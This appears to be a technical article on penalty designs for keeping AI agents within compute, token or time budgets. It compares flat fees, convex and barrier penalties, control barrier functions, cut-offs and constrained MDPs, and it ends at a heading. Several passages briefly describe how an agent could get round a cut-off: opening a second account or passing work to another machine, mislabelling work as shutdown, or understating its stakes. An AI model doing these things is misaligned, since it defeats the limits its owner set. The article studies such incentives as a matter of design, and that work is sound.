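# Convex, barrier and control-barrier penalties for keeping agents away from resource limits

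## Budgets, penalties and stakes

A resource penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward as the agent uses up a limited resource such as computation, money, energy or time. The aim is for the agent to do its task and stop short of the limit without supervision. The mathematics comes from two older fields. Optimization, the study of finding the best solution under constraints, supplied penalty and barrier functions, which give worse scores to solutions near or beyond a boundary. Control theory, which deals with steering machines such as cars and robots, supplied the control barrier function, which limits how quickly a machine may approach danger.

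Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents built on language models ran over their budgets. An agent can do this just by retrying a failed step at a few cents a time, and the bill can reach thousands of dollars before an operator notices. Khan drew the cases from public reports on GitHub, so they show that the failure recurs across 21 software frameworks, but not how common it is. Retry loops overspend by accident, and the harder case is an agent that tracks its spending correctly and goes over budget anyway because the task is worth it.

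### An agent with 100 compute-hours

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring their actions. The system, called an agent, repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The value function gives that expected sum from any starting situation. An agent two steps away from finishing a high-reward task is in a high-value situation even if its next step earns no reward.

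Suppose an agent runs simulations to improve the design of a heat pump, and its owner gives it a budget, B, of 100 compute-hours, where a compute-hour is one server running for one hour. The spend, c, is the hours used so far, and the slack, s = B − c, is the hours left, so after 70 hours the slack is 30. A run whose spend exceeds the budget is an overrun. The owner scores the agent's work in points, and the stakes, G, are how many points one more hour of spending is worth. The stakes change during a run, since an hour of simulation may be worth a lot while the design is poor and very little once it is good. A prize, P, is a gain that comes all at once, for example when one more simulation would settle which of two designs is better.

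The agent also has to know its slack to act on it, so designers usually include the remaining budget in what it observes. For a language model, this can be as simple as a line of text at every turn.

### A fixed fee

The simplest penalty is a flat charge, say 50 points for any overrun. Suppose an agent has used its budget of 100 hours, and one more hour would win a prize of 20 points. Crossing the limit would bring 20 − 50 = −30 points, so the agent stops. If the prize is 500 points, crossing brings 450, so the agent continues, maximizing exactly the reward its designer specified. This is an override, in which the task reward outweighs the penalty and the agent crosses the limit or gives up its margin.

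Increasing a flat penalty only raises the gain at which exceeding the limit becomes worthwhile. A penalty of 1,000 deters an agent that would gain 500 but not one that would gain 1,500, so a designer who chooses it assumes that no gain will ever exceed 1,000. The penalty is also the same for an overrun of one hour as for an overrun of a thousand, so once the agent is over the limit, further hours add no penalty. Below the limit the penalty is zero, whether the agent has used five hours or 99.

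*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes a related complaint about deep learning, where developers often turn a requirement into an extra term in the training objective with a fixed coefficient. It argues that the coefficient sets how heavily the requirement weighs against task performance but not the level the model has to meet, so the level that training reaches is a by-product. In one example, a network had to shed half its parameters, and finding a coefficient that gave roughly that result took seven full training runs. The paper recommends stating the limit as a constraint and letting the algorithm raise the coefficient while the model violates the constraint and lower it when there is room to spare. The flat fee is cruder than the penalties the paper examines, but it has the same weakness, because it turns a limit into something the agent can trade against performance.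 The paper does not object to penalties for actual preferences, so it is worth settling early whether 100 hours is a limit or only a preference of the owner's.

### Convex penalties, barriers and control barrier functions

A convex penalty gets steeper as resource use rises, so each hour adds more to it than the one before. For example, when the penalty is the square of the hours spent, divided by 100, the eleventh hour adds 0.21 points and the ninety-first adds 1.81. If an hour of simulation is worth 1 point, the agent stops at about 50 hours, because the next hour would add more to the penalty than it earns. This is better than the flat fee, which has no effect until the limit. But the penalty is finite at the 100-hour limit, where it reaches 100 points, and the hundred-and-first hour adds only 2.01. If an hour is worth 3 points, the agent passes the limit and stops near 150 hours.

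A barrier penalty goes to infinity as slack goes to zero. One version is 100 divided by the slack in hours, which gives 2 points with 50 hours left, 10 with ten hours left, 100 with one hour left and 1,000 with six minutes left. No finite prize can outweigh the penalty for using up the last of the budget, so an agent that knows exactly how much it has used never reaches the limit. A prize can still make it worthwhile to use most of the margin. If the 500-point prize takes 99.7 hours to win, the penalty at the end is about 333 points, so the agent still goes for the prize and finishes with 18 minutes left. The formula breaks down beyond the limit. At one hour over, the slack is −1 and the penalty is −100, which a program would count as a bonus unless it checked for this case.

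A control barrier function (CBF) restricts the agent's actions without changing its reward. The designer picks a function h of the agent's situation that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a budget, h can be the slack. A rule limits how fast h may fall, and the permitted fall shrinks along with h. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) pairs this rule with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks the rule with the nearest one that obeys it. In the heat-pump example, the rule might let the agent use at most a tenth of its slack per step, so 10 hours of slack could fall to 9, then to 8.1. The calculation doesn't include reward, so a prize of 500 gets the same allowance as a prize of 20, provided the filter can predict how much slack an action will use.

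The word "barrier" comes from optimization, and the earliest CBFs in this field used functions that go to infinity at the edge of the safe region. Ames and colleagues say that engineers now mostly prefer an h that stays finite, because it is still meaningful when noise pushes the system outside the safe region, and the rule then drives the system back in. This helps a car that has drifted over a line, but it helps less with a budget, because an agent cannot get back an hour it has already used.

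### Hard cut-offs

A hard cut-off is a mechanism outside the agent that stops it at the limit whatever it prefers. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software framework for language-model agents in which the programs that run the agent count the tokens (word fragments a model reads and writes) in every response and every tool call. They cap the next response at the tokens remaining and end the run once any limited amount reaches zero. A cut-off can also remove options. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues rule out any action that would use more than the agent has left, and prove that its budget can then never go negative. The proof assumes that doing nothing uses none of the budget. This is reasonable for doses of insulin, one of their test cases, but not for clock time, because waiting uses time too.

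A limit that matters probably needs a cut-off, whatever else is used, but the cut-off is only as reliable as its bookkeeping. Version 0.0.3 of the *Concordat* software accepted negative amounts when one agent handed part of its budget to another, which let the first agent's allowance grow, and it ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The next version fixed both faults. Khan points out that budget alerts arrive after the agent has committed the money, whereas a check before each call needs an estimate of what the call will cost. The default estimator in Khan's software set aside four to six times the actual cost to be safe. Even that bound fails for models that bill for hidden reasoning, because the caller's output cap does not limit the length of that reasoning.

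A cut-off on one server can stop an agent there, but it doesn't change what the agent stands to gain. Under the flat fee, the agent with the 500-point prize is still 450 points better off if it finds an extra hour somewhere, so it has a reason to open a second account or pass the work to another machine if it can. The cut-off also gives it no reason to slow down at 95 hours and save its results, so it may run at full speed until the cut-off ends the job halfway through a simulation. Penalties are meant to correct the incentive itself, and a CBF filter at least starts to act long before the limit.

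### Penalties in planning and in training

The calculations so far assume that the agent subtracts the penalty from the prize each time it makes a choice. Some agents do this, using what Murphy calls decision-time planning. Such an agent uses a model of the world to search through possible futures, scores each one by its rewards, takes the first step of the best, observes the result and searches again. If the score includes a penalty, the agent weighs it at every decision, even when the designer never imagined the prize. A designer who finds the penalty curve too weak can change it, and the change takes effect at the next decision. The drawback is that searching at every step is slow.

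Other agents act from a policy they learned in advance, and for them the penalty is computed only during training. A run that exceeds its budget gets a bad score, and the training algorithm makes the actions in that run less likely. The agent may learn a habit such as wrapping up when the counter gets low, because that went along with good scores. It need not represent the penalty or compare it with anything.

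Trained habits of staying within a budget can be fairly robust. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks with budgets and showed them the total and remaining budget at every turn. Before this training, the larger of their two models stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs, even though it could see these figures. Training on task success alone still left compliance weak. Training with a reward of −1 for every overspent run, successful or not, generally produced the best compliance of all the rewards they tried, in tests that did not cut the agent off for overspending. For step budgets, the improvement carried over to budget sizes and a benchmark not used in training.

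That is good evidence that a penalty in training can teach an agent to stay within a budget. Every task in those experiments scored 1 for success within budget, 0 for failure and −1 for success over budget, so overspending to succeed was always worse than giving up. The models never had a task where success was worth 500, so the experiments don't show how they would behave when the stakes are high.

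In practice the two kinds of agent overlap. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead typically relies on a learned value function for everything after that, so it calculates part of the penalty as it plans and estimates the rest from what it learned in training. A trained language model may reason in words about the drawbacks of an action before taking it, and so could come to weigh something like the penalty. A reviewer who reads that a system "has a barrier penalty" should find out where and when that penalty is computed.

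### Inside the limit, and far from it

A designer needs to know whether each of these penalties keeps the agent inside the limit, and whether it keeps the agent far from it. If an agent with a 100-hour limit ends every run with its meter at 99.9 hours, it appears to have six minutes to spare, but if the meter lags by ten minutes, the agent is already over. Most published measures address only whether the agent stayed inside the limit. Lamb and colleagues, for instance, report how often an agent succeeds within its budget, which is what matters if a cut-off is in place, and how often it finishes within the budget with no cut-off. Neither figure measures how much of the budget was left.

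The convex penalty in the example keeps 50 hours in reserve when an hour is worth 1 point, but fails to hold the limit when an hour is worth 3. A CBF instead limits how quickly the agent uses up its safety margin. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), h is a continuous measure of that margin, and the fraction of it that the system may use in one step is adjustable. A fraction of one permits anything short of crossing the limit, while a fraction close to zero makes the filter step in early. At a tenth per step, the heat-pump agent has at least 35 hours left after ten steps, but may have only half an hour left after fifty. If the owner wants 20 hours always in reserve, the designer has to define h as the slack above 20 hours.

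## Deciding what the penalty is charged on

The heat-pump agent's penalty has so far depended on the hours it uses in a single run. A designer who trains or deploys the agent over thousands of runs can base the penalty on the average hours used across runs, the hours used in each run, or how often a run goes over budget. An agent can comfortably meet a limit on one of these while breaking a limit on another, so the designer chooses among them before choosing the curve.

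### Average spend

The usual model of a budget in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions open to the agent, the reward for each action and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A CMDP adds a cost for each action and a limit on the total:

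maximize E[total reward] subject to E[c] ≤ B,

where E is the average over all possible runs. Bounding the average keeps the mathematics simple. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that when the probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program, a type that standard software solves.

Suppose the heat-pump agent finishes half its runs in 50 hours and the other half in 130. Its average is 90 hours, which meets an average limit of 100 with 10 hours of slack. A barrier penalty of 100 divided by the average slack is 10 points, the same as for an agent that always uses 90 hours, even though half of the first agent's runs go over budget by 30 hours. The log barrier in *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) also acts on average cost, so it too gives both agents the same penalty.

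Optimizing under an average limit can produce this kind of mixture. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the budget falls between the amounts two options would use, the best policy picks between them at random, with odds that make average use equal the budget. If the heat-pump agent has only a 50-hour plan and a more valuable 130-hour plan, it takes the longer one 62.5% of the time, which brings the average to the 100-hour limit.

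Tightening the average limit is a wasteful way to prevent overruns. With an average limit of 80 hours, the agent still goes over 100 in 37.5% of runs. The overruns stop only when the limit is lowered to 50, which would also rule out a plan that always takes 95 hours and never overruns. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove more generally that a policy that is optimal under an average limit can exceed a per-run limit by any amount, and that shrinking the average budget until this stops can reduce reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

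A limit on the average also works badly when stakes vary. If an hour is worth 1 point in most runs and 20 in a few, the best policy saves hours on the ordinary runs and uses them on the valuable ones, so the overruns occur where the stakes are highest. Lamb and colleagues raise a similar problem with pooling different budgets, since an agent can exceed the tight budgets and make up for it by staying under the generous ones.

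Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained agents to drive a simulated car to goals while keeping a safety cost within a budget of 25. An agent trained on its average cost across runs had a mean of 24.4, but it went over budget in 36% of runs, and those runs had an average cost of 46. They then trained an agent with a penalty on only the cost above 25 in each run, so that low-cost runs could no longer offset high-cost ones. The share of runs over budget fell to 9%, and reward fell by only 2%.

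### The remaining budget as part of the state

Including the slack in the agent's state also makes a per-run penalty possible. If the slack falls by the amount of the resource each action actually uses, the penalty depends only on the current state and action, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. A barrier penalty can then be charged in instalments, with each step adding only the increase in the penalty. For example, if the penalty is 100 divided by the hours left, going from 50 hours to 40 raises it from 2 points to 2.5, so the agent is charged half a point for those ten hours.

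McMahan and Zhu study the strictest version, in which resource use must stay within budget at every moment of every run. Their example is fuel, since a car "cannot run on expected or future gas". They prove that a policy that ignores past use can be arbitrarily worse than one that takes it into account, because it has to be either too cautious or too risky. The agent needs to remember only the running total. Finding the best policy is still NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficulty depends on how finely resource use is measured, and a budget of 100 hours, counted in whole hours, has only 101 possible amounts left.

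Including the budget in the state does not by itself make a limit apply to each run. Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the budgeted Markov decision process, in which the policy depends on the available budget. Carrara and colleagues extended it to large problems with unknown probabilities. Their agent takes a budget as input and chooses, along with each action, the budget for the next step. One trained model therefore covers a range of budgets, and it did almost as well as a set of models trained separately at different penalty weights. But the constraint is still on *expected* cost, and the agent exceeded even that limit in a driving simulation where the cost was the share of time spent in the oncoming lane. With a budget of zero, the average cost was about 0.1, which Carrara and colleagues attributed to the model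 underestimating future cost.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, limit the cost of each run. Their method subtracts actual costs from the slack and, once the slack is negative, replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty, n, at every step. They prove that if n is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite total penalty stays within budget with probability one, though in practice n has to be finite. On a task of swinging up a pendulum, every test run stayed within budget for all three learning algorithms they adapted, while rival methods trained to limit the average cost went over in some runs. In a harder robot-navigation task, a few runs still went over budget. In a double-pendulum task, an agent that couldn't observe the slack left much of its budget unused and did worse. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly runs, but some returned at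 values of 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs were between zero and one.

This is stronger than the flat penalty for an overrun, because rewards earned after crossing the limit no longer count. But in the paper's formula the replacement starts on the step after the crossing, so a reward earned by the crossing action itself counts in full, and a large enough one outweighs any finite n. A designer can partly fix this by checking the slack left after the action instead of before it.

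Later work applies the idea to language models. *All Language Models Large and Small* (2024) tracks a budget of calls to an expensive model and proves that calls stay within it with probability one. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks separate budgets for tool calls and tokens. Like Sootla and colleagues in one experiment, Moghimi and Ávila Pires train on randomly drawn budgets, so that the owner can change the limit later without retraining.

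### The chance of an overrun

A chance constraint limits how often runs go over budget:

P(c > B) ≤ δ,

where P is probability and δ is the overrun rate the owner accepts. With δ at 5%, the agent that spends 50 or 130 hours fails by a factor of ten.

This constraint is harder to work with than an average because it depends on the whole distribution of spending. Lu and Yi make it manageable by tracking the remaining budget and calculating the chance of an overrun backward from the end of a run. At the end, that chance is one if the remaining budget is negative and zero otherwise. At each earlier step, it is the average of the chances one step later, weighted by the probability of each next state. To keep the number of budget levels finite, they round the starting budget down and each charge up. In whole hours, an action that takes 1.2 hours would count as two, so rounding can only overstate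 the risk. They also aim for an overrun rate somewhat below δ, to allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. Once this margin dominates the data requirement, halving it takes about four times as many samples.

Like the flat fee, a chance constraint ignores the size of an overrun. If it also allows 5% of runs to go over, the best policy uses that allowance where an overrun increases reward the most, so high-stakes runs are more likely to break the limit than ordinary ones.

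### What discounting does to a distant limit

Many learning algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below one. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away counts for 0.99^500, or about 0.7% of its size. A penalty of 1,000 points then counts for less than 7 points now, so an immediate reward of 20 points outweighs it. At γ = 0.999, the same penalty keeps about 61% of its size.

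Discounting the spend, as many CMDP papers do, is even worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that uses one hour per step forever has a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 hours, so it meets a 100-hour budget even though its actual spend grows without limit.

Sootla and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by not discounting the cost, although the reward discount still applied to n. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tracked the budget both with and without discounting, and the discounted version did substantially worse. They suggest this is partly because it divides the running total by γ at every step, which inflates early costs. At γ = 0.99, an hour spent at the start appears as about 152 hours after 500 steps. Lamb and colleagues don't discount at all, which is a sensible default for any task with a fixed end.

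### Leaving enough to stop

Suppose the heat-pump agent has four hours left and needs three to save its results and shut down. It has time to run a two-hour simulation, but not to finish properly afterwards. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) allow an action only if that action plus the least the agent could use afterwards fits within the remaining budget. The simulation would bring the total to at least five hours, so the rule excludes it. Checking only whether the next action fits the budget would be enough if the agent could always stop without using any more of it, but often it can't. In one of the benchmarks Lamb and colleagues used, even declaring a task complete uses some of the budget.

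The rule works exactly when costs are predictable. If shutting down takes either one hour or five, with equal chance, an agent that reserves the average of three hours will run short half the time. Brahmanage and Kumar handle random costs by tracking an adjusted figure instead of the true slack, but their guarantee then covers only average spend. Keeping every run within the limit requires a reserve for the longest shutdown, here five hours. Without a reserve, something else has to end the run. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose software forces it to submit an answer it already has if the budget of model calls runs out first.

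For the same reason, the penalty's limit should be lower than the real one. If the real limit is 100 hours, with five reserved for shutting down and one for delays in the meter, the barrier should be at 94 hours. If a large prize then draws the agent to within 18 minutes of the barrier, it still has more than six hours of actual budget. The hours spent shutting down have to be exempt from the penalty, because otherwise the agent would have to cross the barrier to save its work. The exemption should cover only a fixed shutdown routine, or the agent could gain by labeling ordinary work as shutdown.

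### Which limit to use

An average limit makes sense when many runs draw on one pool. Boutilier and Lu had in mind a large number of processes that affect each other only through a common budget. Ten independent runs of the 50-or-130 agent sharing 1,000 hours exhaust the pool about 17% of the time. A thousand runs sharing 100,000 hours practically never do, though the pool itself still needs a cut-off. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) has a related result for a long series of small decisions about which customers get a promotion. The best plan under an average limit beats the best plan under a hard cap by at most roughly the square root of the number of decisions, so the difference per decision shrinks as the series gets longer.

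If one run can't borrow from another, as with a battery, a deadline or a fixed contract, the penalty should apply to each run separately. The barrier's main advantage is that no finite reward outweighs using up the last of the budget, and this holds for the run in progress only if the penalty is applied per run. A per-run penalty does leave some of the budget unused, especially when resource use is hard to predict.

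A chance constraint suits tasks whose resource use has no firm upper bound, since an agent that accepted no risk could never start them. It works best with a hard cut-off, because the cut-off limits the size of an overrun and δ becomes the share of runs that end unfinished, which an owner can put a price on. The heat-pump agent has a fixed limit and fairly predictable simulations, so it should have a per-run penalty on undiscounted slack, with the barrier at 94 hours.

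## Choosing a curve and its strength when spending is predictable

Once the penalty applies to the slack in each run, the designer of the heat-pump agent still has to choose a curve and its strength. The easiest case is one where the agent knows exactly how long each simulation will take and has an accurate meter. Random spending requires more margin than this case does. The limit in the penalty formula here is B = 100 hours, a round number a few hours below the owner's real limit.

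### Where the agent stops

If each hour earns G points, then c hours earn Gc points, and the agent's score is Gc minus the penalty. Another hour is worth using as long as it adds less than G to the penalty. The amount an extra hour adds is the slope of the penalty curve, so an agent facing a curve that steepens keeps going until

slope of the penalty = G.

If the slope is above G from the outset, the agent doesn't start at all.

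A linear penalty has the same slope everywhere. If the penalty is 2 points per hour, an agent that earns 1 point per hour uses no hours, and one that earns 10 never stops. A linear penalty makes the agent stop partway only if additional hours earn less as the run goes on. Suppose the hour after c hours of work earns 180/c points. The agent then stops at 90 hours, where an hour earns 2 points. If the task becomes ten times as valuable, the agent stops at 900 hours.

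The quadratic penalty in this comparison is zero up to 80 hours and 0.05(c − 80)² after that. Its slope is 0.1(c − 80), so when an hour is worth G points, the agent stops at c = 80 + 10G. It stops at 90 hours when G is 1 and at exactly 100 when G is 2. Each point of G above 2 adds ten hours of overrun.

The log barrier and the inverse barrier are the two examples of barrier functions in MIT's *Barrier Interior Point Algorithms*, a set of lecture notes. The log barrier is −μ ln(s), where s is the slack and μ is the barrier strength. An hour of spending reduces the slack by one, so the slope is μ/s, and setting this equal to G gives

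s = μ/G.

The inverse barrier is ν/s, with a slope of ν/s², so the agent stops at

s = √(ν/G).

For a fair comparison, each curve should make the agent stop with 10 hours left when an hour is worth 1 point. The quadratic already does so, the log barrier needs μ = 10, and the inverse barrier needs ν = 100. No linear penalty can do this if the value of an hour is constant. The table shows how many hours of slack remain when the agent stops.

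| Penalty | G = 1 | G = 10 | G = 100 | G = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear price, 2 points per hour | 100 (never starts) | never stops | never stops | never stops |
| Quadratic, 0.05(c − 80)² above 80 | 10 | −80 | −980 | −9,980 |
| Log barrier, μ = 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Inverse barrier, ν = 100 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 |

Making the quadratic ten times as strong only raises the stakes at which the agent reaches the limit, from 2 points per hour to 20. A quadratic that starts at the limit is worse. With a penalty of 0.05(c − 100)² above 100 hours, the agent overruns by 10G hours, so any positive stakes produce an overrun. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) raises the same objection to a penalty in a popular training algorithm, noting that the best solution under such a penalty often lies outside the limit and approaches it only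 as the coefficient grows very large.

The agent never crosses either barrier, but at stakes of 1,000 the log barrier leaves only 36 seconds of slack and the inverse barrier 19 minutes. Diminishing returns barely help. If an hour is worth 90/c points, the log barrier stops the agent with 10 hours left. If the task becomes ten times as valuable, the slack falls to 1.1 hours, because an hour loses little of its value between 90 hours and 99.

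Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have a more general version of this result. They study machines that have to stay within limits, such as a maximum temperature, while they are still learning. For convex problems, they show that the best point under a log barrier has a slack of at least

μβ / (2mLR),

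where β is the slack at the start, m is the number of limits, R is the width of the permitted range, and L is the fastest rate at which the reward or any limited quantity can change. For the heat-pump agent, β and R are both 100, m is 1 and L is G (for stakes of at least 1), so the bound is μ/(2G), half the exact figure. The guaranteed margin is again proportional to the barrier strength and inversely proportional to the stakes. It also shrinks as limits accumulate. If the agent had separate limits on hours, money and tokens, the guarantee would be a third as large, other things being equal.

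### A prize that comes all at once

That bound needs a finite L, so it doesn't cover a prize, where the reward jumps. Suppose the agent has slack s₀ and can win a prize of P points by running the slack down to s₁. Under the log barrier this raises the penalty by μ ln(s₀/s₁). The agent comes out ahead if the rise is less than P, so the lowest slack it will accept is

s₁ = s₀ · exp(−P/μ).

With μ = 10, an agent with 10 hours of slack will spend all but 0.009 hours (33 seconds) to win a prize of 70 points, and all but about one second for a prize of 105, if winning takes that long. The agent uses only the hours a prize requires, so a prize that takes three hours to win still leaves seven. But ten prizes of 7 points can use as much slack as one prize of 70, because each can roughly halve what remains.

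For the inverse barrier, the rise in the penalty is ν/s₁ − ν/s₀, and the lowest acceptable slack is

s₁ = 1 / (1/s₀ + P/ν).

With the 70-point prize, the agent now has at least 1.25 hours left. It would go down to its last second only for a prize of about 360,000 points. Under the quadratic penalty, a 15-point prize is enough to bring the agent from 90 hours to the limit, and a 70-point prize takes it almost 19 hours past the limit.

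The two barriers differ so much because a logarithm grows very slowly. Each halving of the slack adds 6.9 points to the log barrier, whether from ten hours to five or from two seconds to one, but doubles the inverse barrier. Both penalties are infinite at the limit, but the log barrier stays modest at any slack a real meter can register, so the inverse barrier is the better choice for an agent that might come across large prizes.

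Software also needs a penalty value at and beyond the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. Industrial controllers have the same problem and can fail completely if a disturbance or a faulty sensor reading puts them outside the permitted region. *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (Feller and Ebenbauer, 2015) addresses this with a relaxed barrier, which follows the logarithm inside the limit and then continues smoothly as an ordinary finite penalty. Feller and Ebenbauer can calculate the largest violation this allows in the linear systems they study.

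For a budget, a relaxed barrier brings back the weakness of the convex penalty. Suppose the log barrier with μ = 10 becomes a quadratic in the last six minutes before the limit, with value, slope and curvature matched at the join. The slope at the limit is then 200 points per hour, so the agent goes over whenever extra time is worth more than that per hour. A prize of just over 61 points is also enough to take an agent with 10 hours of slack over the limit. If there is a hard cut-off, it is safer for the planner to forbid every option that reaches the limit.

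### Shadow prices and the central path

The log barrier is common because optimization researchers developed it for a different purpose, which also explains why its margin does not hold. *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (Wright, 2005) reports that barrier methods were widely used in the 1960s but nearly disappeared in the 1970s as newer techniques replaced them. Their descendants, interior-point methods, are now standard. *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?* (2012) compares the barrier to an invisible dog fence whose shock gets stronger as the dog nears the edge of the yard, with μ setting the strength of the shock.

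The theory relies on the shadow price, which is what one more unit of budget would be worth to the agent. Optimization textbooks call it a Lagrange multiplier. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* trace the name "shadow price" to an economic interpretation in which a firm has limited resources for producing goods. With a hard limit and no penalty, an agent that earns G per hour uses all 100 hours, so its shadow price is G and its slack, or unused budget, is zero. If it runs out of useful work after 60 hours, it has 40 hours of slack and a shadow price of zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, call this complementary slackness. At the best solution to a convex problem, each limit has zero slack, a zero shadow price, or both.

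A log barrier changes the zero to μ:

slack × shadow price = μ.

*Complementarity by Construction* (2026) derives this from the fact that, at the best point, a small change in slack makes no difference to the score. The shadow price therefore equals the slope of the barrier, μ/s, and multiplying both sides by s gives the result. The log-barrier row of the table follows the same rule, since 10 hours at 1 point, 1 hour at 10 points and 0.01 hours at 1,000 points all multiply to 10. As μ varies, the best point traces a curve called the central path, and the rule holds everywhere along it.

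Boyd and Vandenberghe also describe the central path in terms of forces. The objective pulls a particle toward the best solution, and each limit pushes it away with a force equal to one divided by the particle's distance from that limit. If the pull gets stronger, the particle moves closer to the limit until the push balances the pull. The particle never reaches the limit, but a strong enough pull can bring it arbitrarily close.

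A solver uses the barrier to find the best solution under a hard limit. It starts well inside the limits with a large μ, finds the best point, cuts μ by a factor of perhaps 10 or 20, and searches again from there. It repeats this until μ is so small that the barrier hardly affects the answer. Starting with a tiny μ would be simpler, but the barrier then bends so sharply near the limit that Newton's method, which picks each step from the slope and curvature at the current point, works poorly. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) describes the barrier as a smoothing term that the method gradually withdraws.

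For the solver, the margin is an error to remove. Boyd and Vandenberghe write in their chapter *Interior-point methods* that the central path has "no significance beyond the fact that it leads to a solution". In one of their examples, with 100 limits and 50 variables, μ falls by a factor of 100 million. The same reduction would cut the heat-pump agent's 10-hour margin to less than half a millisecond. In *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, Lee, Yang and Park (2026) use a log barrier to calculate the values of actions rather than to protect a budget. They prove that the error in those values has upper and lower bounds proportional to μ. The error therefore remains as long as the barrier is in place, which is bad for accuracy, but a designer who wants a margin relies on it.

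The agent's slack depends only on the ratio of μ to G, so multiplying the stakes by ten has the same effect as dividing μ by ten. The four columns of the table also show the results a solver would get in four successive rounds as it deliberately shrinks μ to reduce the slack. Higher stakes reduce the owner's margin in the same way. A designer who copies the solver's schedule for shrinking μ removes that margin even when the stakes stay the same.

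The alternative is to keep μ fixed, as control engineers have done for over twenty years in model predictive control, their version of decision-time planning. *Barrier function based model predictive control* proposes a controller whose barrier weight stays positive, and may be large, and notes that this makes the controller cautious near its limits. Ordinary predictive control is the special case in which the weight goes to zero. These controllers usually have a fixed objective, such as holding a set temperature, so a fixed weight keeps their caution fairly steady. It does not do so for an agent whose stakes vary by a factor of 1,000.

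### Choosing the strength

A penalty's strength is often chosen by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best. Liu and colleagues found that a weaker log barrier tends to give higher reward and higher cost but takes longer to train, and they suggest a binary search for a good setting. Such searches tend to favor weak barriers because unused hours earn no reward. A margin therefore needs to be set as a separate requirement, which the stopping-point formulas convert into a value for μ or ν.

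To keep at least s_min hours at the highest stakes the designer expects, G_max, the strengths have to be

μ = s_min × G_max and ν = s_min² × G_max.

Suppose the owner wants 5 hours left even when an hour is worth 20 points. The log barrier then needs μ = 100. In an ordinary run, where an hour is worth 1 point, that setting keeps 100 hours unused, so the agent never starts. The inverse barrier needs ν = 500, which keeps about 22 hours unused in an ordinary run. This still wastes a lot of time if most runs are ordinary, but the agent does some work.

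If the highest stakes are k times the ordinary ones, the reserve in an ordinary run is k times s_min with the log barrier and √k times s_min with the inverse barrier. Steeper curves shrink the reserve further. With a penalty proportional to 1/s³, the multiple is the fourth root of k, so the reserve in an ordinary run is under 11 hours for the same requirement. As the power increases, the curve approaches a hard limit at 5 hours of slack.

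A barrier can also stop worthwhile work long before the agent nears the limit. With 100 hours left, the log barrier with μ = 10 already has a slope of 0.1, so the agent turns down any task worth less than 0.1 points per hour, even one that takes only an hour. Feller and Ebenbauer describe recentering, which subtracts the barrier's slope at a chosen reference point. If that point is the full budget B, the slope with s hours left becomes μ/s − μ/B, which is zero at the start of the run and nearly unchanged close to the limit. With recentering, the agent stops with 9.1 hours left instead of 10 when work is worth 1 point per hour, and uses 33 hours instead of none when work is worth 0.05 points per hour.

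If the owner knows the stakes before a run, the strength can scale with them. Setting μ = 10G for the log barrier or ν = 100G for the inverse barrier gives a slack of 10 hours at any stakes. This amounts to dividing the reward by G, so that the agent weighs the penalty against a task of standard value. Scaling avoids the large reserve in ordinary runs, but it depends on a good estimate of the stakes. If an hour turns out to be worth four times the estimate, the log barrier leaves 2.5 hours and the inverse barrier leaves 5. The estimate also omits any prize that appears halfway through the run. It should come from somewhere other than the agent, since an understated G weakens the barrier and lets the agent use more hours.

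A penalty's strength may also need rescaling when units change. The log barrier's μ is in points, so if a programmer multiplies all rewards by ten to help training and leaves μ alone, the margin falls to a tenth even though the task is the same. The inverse barrier's ν is in points times hours, so it also depends on the units of the meter. If the meter switches from hours to minutes and ν stays at 100, the agent keeps 77 minutes in reserve instead of 10 hours. A programmer can catch either mistake by calculating the expected slack at two or three levels of stakes and comparing it with the slack the agent actually leaves.

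### Moving the barrier to secure a distance

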